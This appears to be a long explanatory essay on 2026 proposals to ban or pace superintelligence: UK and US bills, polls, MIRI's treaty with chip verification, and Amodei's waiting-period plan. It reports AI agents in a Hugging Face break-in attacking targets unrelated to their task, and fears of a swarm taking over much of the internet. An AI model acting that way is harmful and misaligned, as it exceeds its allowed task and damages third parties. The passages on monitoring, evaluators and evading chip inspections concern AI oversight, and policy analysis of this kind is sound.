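Suppose a London company trains a better programming assistant. Even if the company has no interest in hacking, a model that is better at finding bugs is usually better at exploiting them. If an expert would call that improvement in hacking ability meaningful, the draft presumes that the company created a substantial risk of superintelligence. If the company had also skipped a required precaution connected with that risk, that would establish recklessness unless it had evidence to the contrary. If it had followed all the rules, a court would still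 ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. The company could cite extra precautions that made superintelligence less likely, but not ones meant to contain a superintelligence once it existed, so work on monitoring or alignment might not help its defence much.

A security firm would be at greater legal risk if it trained a model to break into networks so that it could warn clients about weak points. The firm would be deliberately improving the model's hacking ability, which the draft treats as facilitating superintelligence, and its good intentions would be no defence. The ban also applies to the government and has no exemption for research, so even the AI Security Institute might need to be careful about training a model to reveal how well it can hack.

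The third skill could cover ordinary products, such as software that pays a firm's suppliers without real supervision, because that software controls money and uses it to buy services. The minister could, and probably would, narrow the description in regulations, but most of these regulations would take effect unless Parliament voted to reject them. MPs who passed the bill would be leaving one minister to draw much of the line between legal and illegal AI.

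Under the draft, individuals could get life imprisonment for offences involving superintelligence or automated research. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion would risk a fine of £1 billion, and up to £1.4 million more for each day it continued. The court would also order the destruction of the model's weights, except where it needed them as evidence. The minister would set the fine for breaking only the precaution rules, but the draft's penalty clause refers to the wrong subsection and would need correcting.

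These rules apply only to work done in substantial part in Britain. That would probably include work by Google DeepMind's researchers in London even if they used chips in Iowa, because the draft counts technical and organisational steps as well as computing. The rules would not stop a company from continuing the work if it moved those researchers to California.

### What the public thinks

Several polls have found majorities for a ban or for strict conditions.

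| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes, 16% no |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid developing "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% yes |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April and May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
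| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% wanted fast development with little regulation |

The wording of the questions matters more than random error, which is only about two percentage points either way with samples this large. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe with people who would never allow it, and these two groups would disagree about a ban as soon as scientists declared it safe. Three of the four polls were conducted for groups that campaign for restrictions. That doesn't make the answers false, but such groups have little reason to ask how many people would still want a ban if it delayed a cancer drug or if China refused to join.

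In Gallup's poll, about 79% of respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people must therefore want both safety rules and an American lead. Politicians could support opposite policies by accurately quoting the answers to one question and leaving out the other.

These polls are decent evidence that voters in both countries have not consented to a race to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that they consent to these bills, because the pollsters did not ask about life sentences, secret tests by inspectors or a register of computing customers.

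In a deliberative exercise, people drawn roughly at random hear evidence and question experts before they give their views. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran one in October 2023 on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Belgium brought together 60 citizens, chosen by lot, over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss Europe's approach to AI in general. Neither exercise covered whether anyone should build superintelligence.

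A government could hold one on that question fairly cheaply. The participants could hear from Bengio and Narayanan, learn the drawbacks of each policy, and vote before and after. If support for a ban held up, that would be better evidence of informed opinion than any of these polls. The result would not be consent, since millions of other voters would not have heard the evidence, but it could inform an election or referendum in which they voted. It might also provide a definite way to measure whether the Statement's second condition had been met.

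### An international ban

A national ban leaves other countries free to develop superintelligence. The Turkish site Mynet reports in *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* that Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, accepts this and thinks only international agreements can address it. Both bills would therefore commit their governments to seeking a global ban. The UK draft would also require ministers to call an international meeting in each half of the year and rehearse their response to a superintelligence every six months.

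The case for a treaty is that countries might race to build superintelligence because they expect others to, even if each would prefer that nobody built it. Each would have less reason to continue if it could see that the others had stopped. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026), peers cited arms treaties and limits on embryo research as precedents. Time's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) cited the agreement to protect the ozone layer. That precedent is encouraging, but it was an easier case because manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals, while a country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute for the power it expected to gain. The embryo limit is closer in one respect, because scientists in many countries stopped experiments at 14 days for decades even though they might have learned a great deal by continuing.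 However, there was no military demand for their results.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence since the 2000s. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also stop research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations of the agreement easier to hide. People could keep using existing AI.

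The limit is low enough to prohibit training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2024. The American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times the limit, and it only determines which systems the pause would cover.

Verification starts with the chips. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to their buyers. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was doing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take

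10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the banned level. They could reach the monitored level in 18 days, so small clusters would not be entirely harmless.

Suppose a state hides 1,000 chips. If the world has ten million, inspectors could account for 99.99% of them and still miss these 1,000. The hidden cluster could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in a month, but would need more than nine years for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, like the earlier example for Biden's threshold. That gives intelligence agencies a lot of time to find it. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same performance would take 1/27 as much computation, and the hidden cluster could reach it in about four months.

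This is why the MIRI plan restricts research as well as chips. The research restrictions are also the plan's weakest part, because inspectors can count chips, while a better training method can be written down in a few pages and is much harder to find. Scher and colleagues would rely on laws, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find banned research. These methods might detect it at a company with a thousand employees but would probably miss it in a group of five. Missing a small group matters less if it cannot get enough chips to test its ideas, so the restrictions on chips and research each make up for some of the other's weakness.

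Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that better AI methods could undermine it. They also accepted that governments still lacked the political will. The longer states wait, the less computation a dangerous model may need, and the more intrusive a treaty would have to be to be as effective.

### The case against a ban

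The complaint that superintelligence is too vague a concept matters more once people can go to prison for building it. The two bills partly support this complaint because they define superintelligence differently. Banning things that officials can observe, such as very large training runs or AI that designs its successors, avoids the problem but also bans some harmless AI. Reason magazine objects that the American bill never defines recursive self-improvement and would punish developers for what their systems might lead to. Casar's skinny bill would be an improvement if it precisely described one forbidden activity, such as letting AI choose and run training experiments for its successor without a person understanding and approving each one.

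Another objection is that rivals would not comply. If only Britain and the United States stopped, the lead would probably pass to China, whose best models were already only months behind. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban in one country, but it applies differently to a treaty with inspections, which give each side a chance to detect cheating before it becomes decisive. A legislature could also write a ban that took effect only once specified countries had joined, though neither bill does this. MIRI's coalition would still have to deal with countries that refused to join, and if it threatened to attack their data centres, it would face most of the problems of deterrence by sabotage.

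A ban would also give up benefits. Supporters reply that people could keep today's AI and build specialised tools for science and medicine. This reply is convincing for a ban on superintelligence alone, but less so for limits on general training, because the general models that worry governments are also the ones that help most with mathematics and drug research. Under the American pause, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. A company that found a dangerous flaw in a model might be unable to retrain it to make it safer. An exception for repairs would solve this, but it would give developers an incentive to call every improvement a repair.

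The pause also has no fixed end. The Department of Homeland Security, created by Congress in November 2002, opened in March 2003, but it was mostly a merger of 22 existing agencies. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire scarce experts at government salaries. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by declaring the department ready after writing weak rules. An end date that Congress could vote to extend would leave the length of the pause to elected legislators.

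Enforcement may threaten liberty even if the ban works. Under the UK draft, inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant, test AI systems in secret and forbid the company to keep the results. The Home Secretary could stop an activity by notice if they reasonably believed somebody was likely to break the law. The draft sets no maximum length for these notices and gives no special right of appeal. Emergency directions could apply to people who had broken no rule and last up to six months. The minister would have to give Parliament reasons only when renewing them.

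The American ban on possession could intrude more on private life. Anyone can download a powerful open model, and a student whose copy could hack into computers might be breaking the law by keeping it on a laptop. Prosecutors would probably not pursue most such cases, but a law that makes many people guilty lets officials choose whom to charge.

Supporters can reasonably answer that states already control things like plutonium and dangerous viruses, and that a superintelligence could threaten liberty far more than an inspector does. That justifies strong powers over a few hundred large data centres, but much weaker powers over software that millions of people already have. The UK draft could keep its inspections and add warrants, a time limit on notices and a quick appeal to a judge. Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but wants to slow development at the frontier.

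### Why the British government refused

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government announced that it would not back it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers thought a ban was not the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In November 2025 ministers had told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

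Three days after the bill's introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind and pursue a treaty during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Burnham has promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a global code, though the code would not necessarily include a ban.

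Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law, Breese reports. A developer who trains on other people's work without permission may have to pay them, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A developer could also buy licences, use its own data or train abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain.

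A shortage of data centres does not work well as a ban either, particularly when the government is trying to build more of them. If Narayan were right that superintelligence was already illegal, the government would lose little by passing a short law to confirm it. There are good reasons to reject Sobel's much longer bill, mainly that it would also cover ordinary software, but Narayan did not need to claim that copyright law already banned superintelligence.

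## September to December 2026: The argument over slowing down

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for limits on how fast they could develop AI. They wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. They did not want the bans that Sanders and Sobel had proposed. Some critics thought pacing would help China or the companies themselves, and others thought it was far too weak.

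### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in 6abc, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

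Despite that headline, the employees were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Their request was more careful than the 2023 letter's call for a pause. OpenAI endorsed the new letter and expected the world to need to pace AI at some point, according to its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The employees turned to the government because each laboratory has a reason to keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Altman said the break-in had led OpenAI to pause its own training for a time, which shows that a company will sometimes stop alone after a scare, though stopping alone for a year is much harder.

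### Amodei's three steps

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

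He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two would be useful. This is a fair answer to the old question of what anyone would do with the extra time, but it also means that the value of that time depends on what research the companies do.

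Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

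Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the call. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, and Altman soon did the same for OpenAI.

The evaluators matter because a promise to slow down is worthless if nobody can check it. An outsider who tests a finished model cannot tell whether the company skipped a precaution during training, but someone who can read the company's internal messages and training logs might. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. Six researchers from the evaluator METR have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but found that the laboratories had not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

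Banking also shows that access alone does not ensure that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the legal power to make the bank fix them, but they did not do so in time. METR's researchers have no such powers, so they depend on Anthropic to act on what they find.

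### Trump's answer and the White House accord

Trump rejected the call two days after the essay. He asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins".

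But on September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord covers risks such as hacking and biological threats. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and nobody can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

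IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a sentence that may matter more than the rest: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Supporters of a future bill could therefore present it as putting into law what the president has already signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that Trump was considering a ten-member AI safety committee but did not explain who would sit on it or what it could do.

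On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The official American term now covers spam filters as well as the hypothetical system that Sanders wants to ban, so anyone drafting a law on superintelligence will have to define it even more carefully.

### Is AI research speeding up?

The case for pacing depends heavily on whether AI is already accelerating its own development. In November, METR published a report on this question based on its work at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted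 some of the evidence.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, AI alone then speeds up progress by

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times

so a year's progress at the old rate takes about seven months. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all brought their forecasts forward. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks superintelligence may come very soon. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up.

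A factor of 1.7 is a large effect, but it comes from one company over about a year, and the 80% figure was a guess. The factor also measures how fast models improve, not whether AI can choose the right experiments by itself. Epoch AI found in October that AI did this badly. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires the factor to keep growing. If it stayed at 1.7, AI would advance at a faster but steady rate, so governments would have less time but would not face a runaway process.

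### Five rules for a law

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements.

| Element | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publish serious incidents | A company can write a reassuring report |
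| Testing and auditing | A government agency or a licensed outside body tests the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use | Nobody agrees on how to measure the risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders roughly the access of an employee | Trade secrets |
| A speed limit | A much stronger model may not help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Defining "much stronger" and "help" |
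| Pacing | The government can block training or use if capabilities pass set levels and safeguards have not kept up | Measuring capabilities and safeguards on comparable scales |

The power to block internal use goes beyond Anthropic's June framework, which focused on releases. That power would cover systems like the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules.

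The fifth element needs some way of measuring capability before a model is finished. On November 22 OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next word an average probability of p (strictly, a geometric average), then

perplexity = 1/p

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Altman hoped the field could agree on common limits, and OpenAI published its own internal figures as a start.

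Perplexity has one major advantage over a compute threshold, because it also falls when a company trains more efficiently. But it measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in those years, which came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a company splits text into pieces, so an inspector would have to run the same test on every model.

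Altman and Brockman published another proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they wanted flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This was a real change for OpenAI, which had not publicly proposed such a limit in April. But setting one would require a scale for measuring intelligence above the human level, which does not exist.

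### How a waiting period works

The waiting period is the most original part of Amodei's plan. A company could finish a new model and sell it, but could not use it to make its next models more capable until the wait ended. This would give people time to study the new model before the company used it to improve the next one.

Suppose each generation takes T days when the newest model helps, and the law adds a wait of W days. During the wait, researchers can still work with the previous model, at a fraction r of the speed. They complete rW days' worth of work before the wait ends, so each generation takes

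T + W(1 − r)

days in all. If T is 120 days, the number of generations a year is as follows.

| Waiting period | No progress without the newest model (r = 0) | The old model gives two-thirds of the speed (r = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The full slowdown occurs only if the newest model's help determines the pace of research. If chips, experiments or the old model matter more, a 60-day wait delays the company by only 20 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI assists researchers, and a much larger effect once AI does most of the research. If research cannot advance without the newest model, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, however fast that model works. Amodei compares this to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*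 (2026).

The rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into five small ones. It could also make each generation a bigger jump. Legislators could close the first loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than its immediate predecessor.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. For example, a model that fixes a fault that makes training runs crash improves both the company's monitoring and its ability to train larger models. An evaluator with access to the logs could at least report how a company classifies such cases.

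### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if the work was not finished. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others would follow.

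Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

| Measure | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
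| A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay does so little mainly because research continues. Anthropic's staff and its existing models can keep improving training methods, so the run starting in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay. A waiting period affects that research directly and applies again with each new model.

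These figures depend on a model with several debatable assumptions. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods, and estimates how much is needed before AI can take over programming at a leading company. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to set that level by estimating how many times as fast a company's software engineers work with AI, subtracting one, and projecting the result forward using its doubling time. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after 18 months. A small error in the doubling time changes the estimated date a lot.

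The group preferred this to an earlier method based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, because nobody knows what task length would show that AI can replace programmers. The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait also generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement. All the estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they offer little to a reader who doubts that AI will automate research soon. The comparison between measures is more reliable than the dates, since it follows from what each measure leaves companies free to do.

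Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's view, because if Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay halves its lead but barely changes when somebody builds a dangerous system. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice something for safety, but not that voluntary delays make the world much safer.

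### The lead over China

Trump's objection can be argued better than he argued it. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. If a 60- to 90-day wait delays the most important capabilities by 3.5 to 5 months and China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to between 1 and 8.5 months. A president who thinks the winner takes everything will not want to give up that much of the lead.

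The delay would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models and sometimes train on their outputs. Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft or copying of models. Defenders of pacing can therefore argue that export controls would make up for the time lost, but this argument supports a slowdown of months, not years.

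Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has shown it. A slightly better model is not enough for military domination, which also takes factories, energy and allies. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those unimportant, it is not obvious that the country that built it would still control it. Trump's slogan has the same weakness.

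The Chinese response was hostile. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, described Amodei's call as an attempt to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage Alberto quotes. The complaint is self-interested but has some merit. Amodei asks China to coordinate on safety while the United States tries to keep it behind, so the third step may look to Beijing like a request to accept second place. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already made a similar criticism of his June essay, in which democracies wall themselves off from autocracies.

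China has proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and Semafor's *View* reports that the country's top diplomat spoke of speeding up its creation. The organisation would give China a part in writing the rules, but would not necessarily commit it to limits on its own laboratories.

### The case that pacing is too weak

Lifland supports most of Amodei's five elements but disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot gain that time by slowing down alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

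The AI Futures Project's version of this, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years and check each other's compliance. The plan is much closer to MIRI's treaty than to Amodei's waiting period. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers", but that people who want to benefit from the growth have to avoid the risks. Semafor's columnist added that today's AI could support years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped.

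The group also doubts the fifth element, which requires officials to judge whether safeguards have kept up, because nobody knows how to measure that. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can assess a safety argument. But a cap, like a compute threshold, would need constant updating as methods improved.

Mowshowitz supports audits and risk reports but doubts that they will restrain a company that wants to evade them. He thinks Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's regulators and another for its real decisions. He also objects that Part 2 does not explain why Amodei believes a company can build superintelligence safely. Amodei promises to stop if he changes his mind but does not say what would change it. On the day the essay came out, Representative Casar replied that "Laws are better"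 than blog posts and again asked for a ban (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

Amodei replies to all of them that a pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states reach superintelligence first, and would give up great benefits. The first two reasons are much weaker against a pause that China has joined and that both sides can verify. He also argues that safe development is possible at a moderate pace. This is his main disagreement with Lifland, and no experiment has settled it so far.

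### Who would gain from the rules?

David Sacks, who had welcomed the voluntary review in June, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and keep everyone else out. According to Freedom Bunker, he added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

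The charge is easier to judge one rule at a time.

| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | Who might gain commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The company with the best model | Rivals just behind it |
| Audits and licensed testers | Every company covered, relative to its size the smallest | The largest companies, and the testers |
| Limits on chip exports and model copying | Chinese laboratories, chipmakers, and customers who like cheap Chinese models | American laboratories, including Anthropic |
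| Liability on top of regulation | AI companies | People whom AI has harmed |

The waiting period does not look like regulatory capture, since Anthropic was among the leaders and would have to wait more often than most companies. Fixed costs are a better reason to suspect capture. If a full set of audits cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion and 4% for one that earned $500 million. The trade measures are the most suspicious, because they would weaken Anthropic's competitors whether or not they made anyone safer. That suspicion justifies asking for separate evidence about the trade measures, but it isn't enough to reject them.

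Much depends on how large a company must be before the rules apply. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would reserve its heaviest duties for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Small startups would fall below those thresholds. But Amuse on X warns that a shortage of licensed testers could have the same effect as a ban. If only three firms qualified as testers and an appointment took nine months, a company about to cross the threshold might run out of money while it waited.

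The bill deals with part of this. It has rules on testers' conflicts of interest and would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there were enough testers and whether new ones could enter the market. Legislators could also charge fees in proportion to revenue, let a government laboratory test any company that could not find a private tester in time, and bar officials for several years from joining a company they had regulated.

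Anthropic's behaviour around its stock market debut gives sceptics some further reason for doubt. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already told investors in October that the training delay was a risk to its business. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The company had also kept releasing new models, including Fable 5.2 ten days before the share sale. None of this shows that the delay was fake, and a false statement to investors would have been illegal. But a company can profit from looking careful, so a regulator should not rely on its word.

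### An agreement to slow down may be illegal

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). American law has forbidden agreements that restrain trade since 1890. If competitors agree not to improve a product, customers pay the same price for a worse product than they would otherwise get.

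The case looks weak where it rests on public statements. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. A private timetable for training runs would carry much more legal risk. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on price competition among its members by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety.

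Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their view seems right, because guidance could make clear that companies may share test methods and warn each other about attacks, but may not divide up customers or agree on release dates. A waiting period set by law would not require companies to agree with each other, because each would be obeying the law.

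### Who should set the pace

The antitrust problem is inconvenient for the companies, but it helps democratic control by moving the decision about speed from private meetings to Congress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning it and wants the public to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

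Anthropic's six-week delay may have been a good decision, but it was not democratic control as this account defines it. Executives chose its length, will decide whether the results are good enough, and can end it on any day. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, and voters who thought six weeks too short or too long had no way to change it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's defence that laws take time and AI is moving fast, so companies should set standards in the meantime. That argument justifies voluntary limits as a stopgap. By November Amodei had concluded that only a law could make every company comply.

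His law would improve matters a good deal. Elected representatives would choose the length of the wait, and citizens could vote for candidates who wanted a different one. But an agency that the president could influence would have discretion to extend the wait "substantially". Congress could set a minimum that only Congress may shorten, and require published reasons for any extension. Even then, the public would have more control over how fast AI develops than over what is eventually built. A country that makes each generation wait 90 days will still reach superintelligence if it is technically possible, unless somebody has the power to block the last step and is willing to use it.

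There is decent evidence that the public wants Congress to act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question did not mention waiting periods or China, so legislators cannot tell from the answers which rules to choose.

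### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. AI seemed to decide few races, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, but groups that campaigned for AI safety did well and industry groups did poorly. The result is therefore a mandate to do something about AI, but it hardly shows whether voters want AI development to slow down.

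Casar's ban has little chance of becoming law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, and if Trump vetoed the ban, Democrats would need Republican help to override him. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Narrower bills have sponsors from both parties. They include the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Like the bills to ban superintelligence, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

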